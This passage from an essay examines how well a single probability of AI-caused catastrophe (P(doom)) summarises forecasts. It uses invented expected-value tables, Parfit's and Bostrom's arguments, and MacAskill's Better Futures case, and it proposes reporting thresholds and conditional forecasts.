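There is better evidence that the same number can hide disagreement. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen. In the 2023 study, for example, six members of the concerned group thought explosive economic growth would lower the risk of existential catastrophe, while five thought it would raise it.

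People may also agree on a probability but disagree on what to do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who lead AI companies, had mentioned probabilities of about 10% to 25% while their companies kept developing AI. The concerned group's median of 20% is within that range. Someone who wants to ban advanced AI could give the same figure as someone building it, and their choices may differ because they disagree about its benefits or about whether a rival would build it anyway.

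### What happens if there is no catastrophe

Most importantly, a probability of catastrophe leaves out how good or bad the other possible futures are. *The Economics of p(doom)* makes this point about scenarios that have the same P(doom) but different economic growth and social welfare. In the 2023 survey of eleven outcomes, the group more worried about extinction also gave flourishing the higher probability, which readers could not have inferred from its P(doom).

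Expected value is one way to compare whole forecasts. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, it comes from multiplying the probability of each outcome by that outcome's value. The products then have to be added together. Suppose flourishing is worth 100, a world much like today's 50, extinction 0 and a lasting dictatorship −20. Three people, A, B and C, make these invented forecasts:

| | A | B | C |
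|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Lasting dictatorship | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A world much like today's | 15% | 40% | 5% |
| Flourishing | 80% | 30% | 85% |
| Expected value | 87.5 | 45 | 87.5 |
| Expected value if extinction is worth −1,000 | 37.5 | −5 | −12.5 |

For B, the first calculation is:

0.05 × 0 + 0.25 × (−20) + 0.40 × 50 + 0.30 × 100 = 45

A and B give extinction the same probability, but A's future has nearly twice the expected value of B's. C thinks extinction is twice as likely as A does but also gives flourishing a higher probability, so C's future has the same expected value as A's. Anyone who saw only the three probabilities of extinction would judge C's future the worst and A's and B's equally good.

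The ranking also depends on the value assigned to each outcome. If extinction is worth −1,000, A's future is still the best, but C's becomes worse than B's. C's is worse than B's whenever extinction is worth less than −850. People who agree on every probability in the table could therefore still disagree about whether B's future is better than C's.

A broader definition of catastrophe would help a little. If it included lasting dictatorship, B's probability would be 30%, which would reveal most of what worries B. It still wouldn't show whether someone expects flourishing or life much as it is now if catastrophe doesn't happen.

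A probability that AI causes a catastrophe also leaves out catastrophes that AI might prevent. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives a made-up example in which AI has a 5% chance of causing an avoidable doom and a 15% chance of preventing one. If those were the only effects, AI would make humanity safer overall, but a survey about the dangers of AI would record only the 5%.

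### In defence of one number

The best argument for concentrating on existential catastrophe is that humanity can recover from most other disasters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild a civilisation that might last for a very long time. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

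Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2013 to propose that, as a rule of thumb, people who want to help humanity as a whole should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, the probability of existential catastrophe is the number that matters most, though Bostrom defined existential catastrophe much more broadly than extinction.

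That wider definition matters because Parfit's argument does not show that extinction is worse than every future in which people survive. Future generations would also have to live under a lasting dictatorship. If every outcome in the example lasted a thousand generations, all the values would be a thousand times as large. Extinction would still be worth 0, the dictatorship would still be worse than extinction, and A and C would still tie.

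Valuing extinction at −1,000 assumes that future generations count and that, compared with extinction, a permanent dictatorship is nearly as good as flourishing. Adding 1,000 to every value doesn't change the ranking, but it makes extinction worth 0, dictatorship 980, a world like today's 1,050 and flourishing 1,100. On this scale, dictatorship is worth 89% as much as flourishing. The possibility that a terrible regime might one day fall doesn't justify this, because the dictatorship being valued is permanent.

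Extinction also has the advantage of being comparatively easy to define. Forecasters can agree on whether anyone is left alive without agreeing on what makes a society good, whereas FRI never found a satisfactory test for dystopia. People may still disagree about whether AI caused an extinction, but that dispute is narrower than one about what makes life worth living.

A single number also makes it easy to compare threats. In a 2025 EA Forum discussion, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, one writer put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 50% from AI, 1% from an engineered pandemic and 0.3% from nuclear war. The writer described these estimates as poorly thought out, but readers can immediately see that the writer considers AI the greatest of the three dangers. Comparing eleven outcomes for each threat would take much longer.

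Finally, researchers can track a single probability over time if the question and method stay the same. AI Impacts has asked researchers the same direct question about extinction and disempowerment in several surveys, so the answers can be compared. Robins's estimates show how a change in question or method can make such a comparison misleading. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives his 2025 estimate as 3.38%, slightly higher than the 2.76% in the earlier version. His P(doom) therefore appears to have risen about fivefold in a year, to 17.42%.

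Most of that rise came from a new method. Before allowing for other people's views, his estimate went from 37.5% to only 42.22%. In 2026 he gave this estimate a weight of 40% and superforecasters' 0.88% forecast for 2050 a weight of 60%. Using the new method with the old estimate gives:

0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 0.88% ≈ 15.5%

Changing the method therefore accounts for about 12 of the 14 percentage points. The average also mixes different events, because the superforecasters' 0.88% was the probability of AI killing at least 10% of humanity, which is not what Robins means by doom.

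His P(doom) leaves out another change. He doubled the probability he gave to coming close to doom but escaping, from 7.28% to 14.58%, so he now thinks a safe future is more likely to depend on a narrow escape.

### Better Futures

*Better Futures* (2025) is the most direct challenge to concentrating on survival. This essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argues that improving the futures in which people survive may matter as much as making survival more likely.

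MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, express the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two factors, S and F. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided, as a share of the best future people could feasibly achieve.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that is only 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%:

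0.20 × 10% = 2%

Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the chance of survival at 80%, would add the missing 90%:

0.80 × 90% = 72%

The second improvement is 36 times as large. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the entire risk to survival. If survival is 95% likely and the future is 5% as good as it could be, the ratio becomes 361.

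Two people with the same P(doom) can therefore have different priorities. In the earlier example, A and B both give extinction a 5% chance. If extinction is worth 0 and flourishing 100, removing the risk of extinction would raise the expected value of the future by 4.6 points for A and 2.4 for B. Making every surviving future flourish would add 7.5 points for A and 50 for B, so B has far more reason to work on preventing dictatorship.

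MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated or still vulnerable, so its future may be worse than average. He also thinks most people already care a great deal about avoiding disasters that might kill them and their families, and much less about whether the distant future is as good as possible. Extra work on improving the distant future might therefore achieve more than extra work on preventing such disasters.

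The main reply is that the long-run future may be very hard to improve. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that improving the future and ensuring survival have roughly similar priority. Even if there is 36 times as much to gain from improving the future, a year of work on survival could do more good if it made much faster progress. He suggests trying to prevent small groups from seizing power and giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, but it is hard to measure how much such work would improve the next thousand years.

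The 10% is also open to question. MacAskill argues that a society like ours without its most obvious flaws might still be far worse than the best feasible future. Someone who thinks such a society would be 90% as good as the best would reach the opposite conclusion. With an 80% chance of survival, making survival certain would add 18% of the best future's value, while perfecting the future would add only 8%. The argument depends on a judgement about how good the best futures could be, and there is even less evidence about that than about the risk of extinction.

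A different objection is that people have special obligations to those alive today, for whom avoiding disaster matters more than perfecting a distant future. MacAskill accepts that such obligations generally favour work on survival. Another objection is that people might disagree about what an ideal future would look like, or try to impose their own version. He agrees that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake, and recommends aiming instead for "viatopia", his term for a society with little existential risk that keeps many options open and can work out for itself what is best.

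If MacAskill is right about how good the future could be, even the longer surveys miss an important difference between good futures. In FRI's 2023 survey, "flourishing" would include both a nearly perfect future and a pleasant one that fell far short of the best.

### Reporting more than one number

Researchers can keep more information without asking the public to read a long list of futures. One option is to give the probability of crossing several thresholds. For the three invented forecasts, these would be:

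| Probability of… | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or lasting dictatorship | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Anything short of flourishing | 20% | 70% | 15% |

These three rows contain all the information in the original forecasts. For instance, subtracting B's first figure from B's second gives the 25% chance of dictatorship. FRI's 2022 tournament used a simpler version with two thresholds, both concerning deaths.

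A full distribution is better when researchers want to know which futures people expect. But it takes longer to fill in, and researchers need to ask directly about a few combined outcomes, because adding the medians for separate outcomes can be misleading.

Conditional forecasts are more useful than a single probability for choosing between policies. In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky argues that the probability of doom should depend on what people do. A forecaster might say that extinction is 10% likely if companies race one another and 3% likely if governments enforce safety rules. A government could learn much more from these two figures than from an overall 6%, as long as the forecaster had considered the effect of the rules and not just what their existence would reveal about the world.

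Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction than ask for a probability. Their answers would reveal more about how they think AI works, but researchers couldn't average them or score them for accuracy.

Forecasts in richer formats can be misquoted too. A comment under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* warns that if people forecast what would happen were someone to build superintelligence soon with present techniques, others will leave out the condition when they quote the answer. FRI made a similar mistake when it first reported its panel's predicted vote shares as probabilities.

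*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that anyone who gives a probability specify the event, the period, how AI is being used and the assumptions behind the estimate. Person B could do much of this in one sentence by saying, "If AI progress continues at its present pace, I think there is a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, a 25% chance of a lasting dictatorship and a 30% chance that people flourish."
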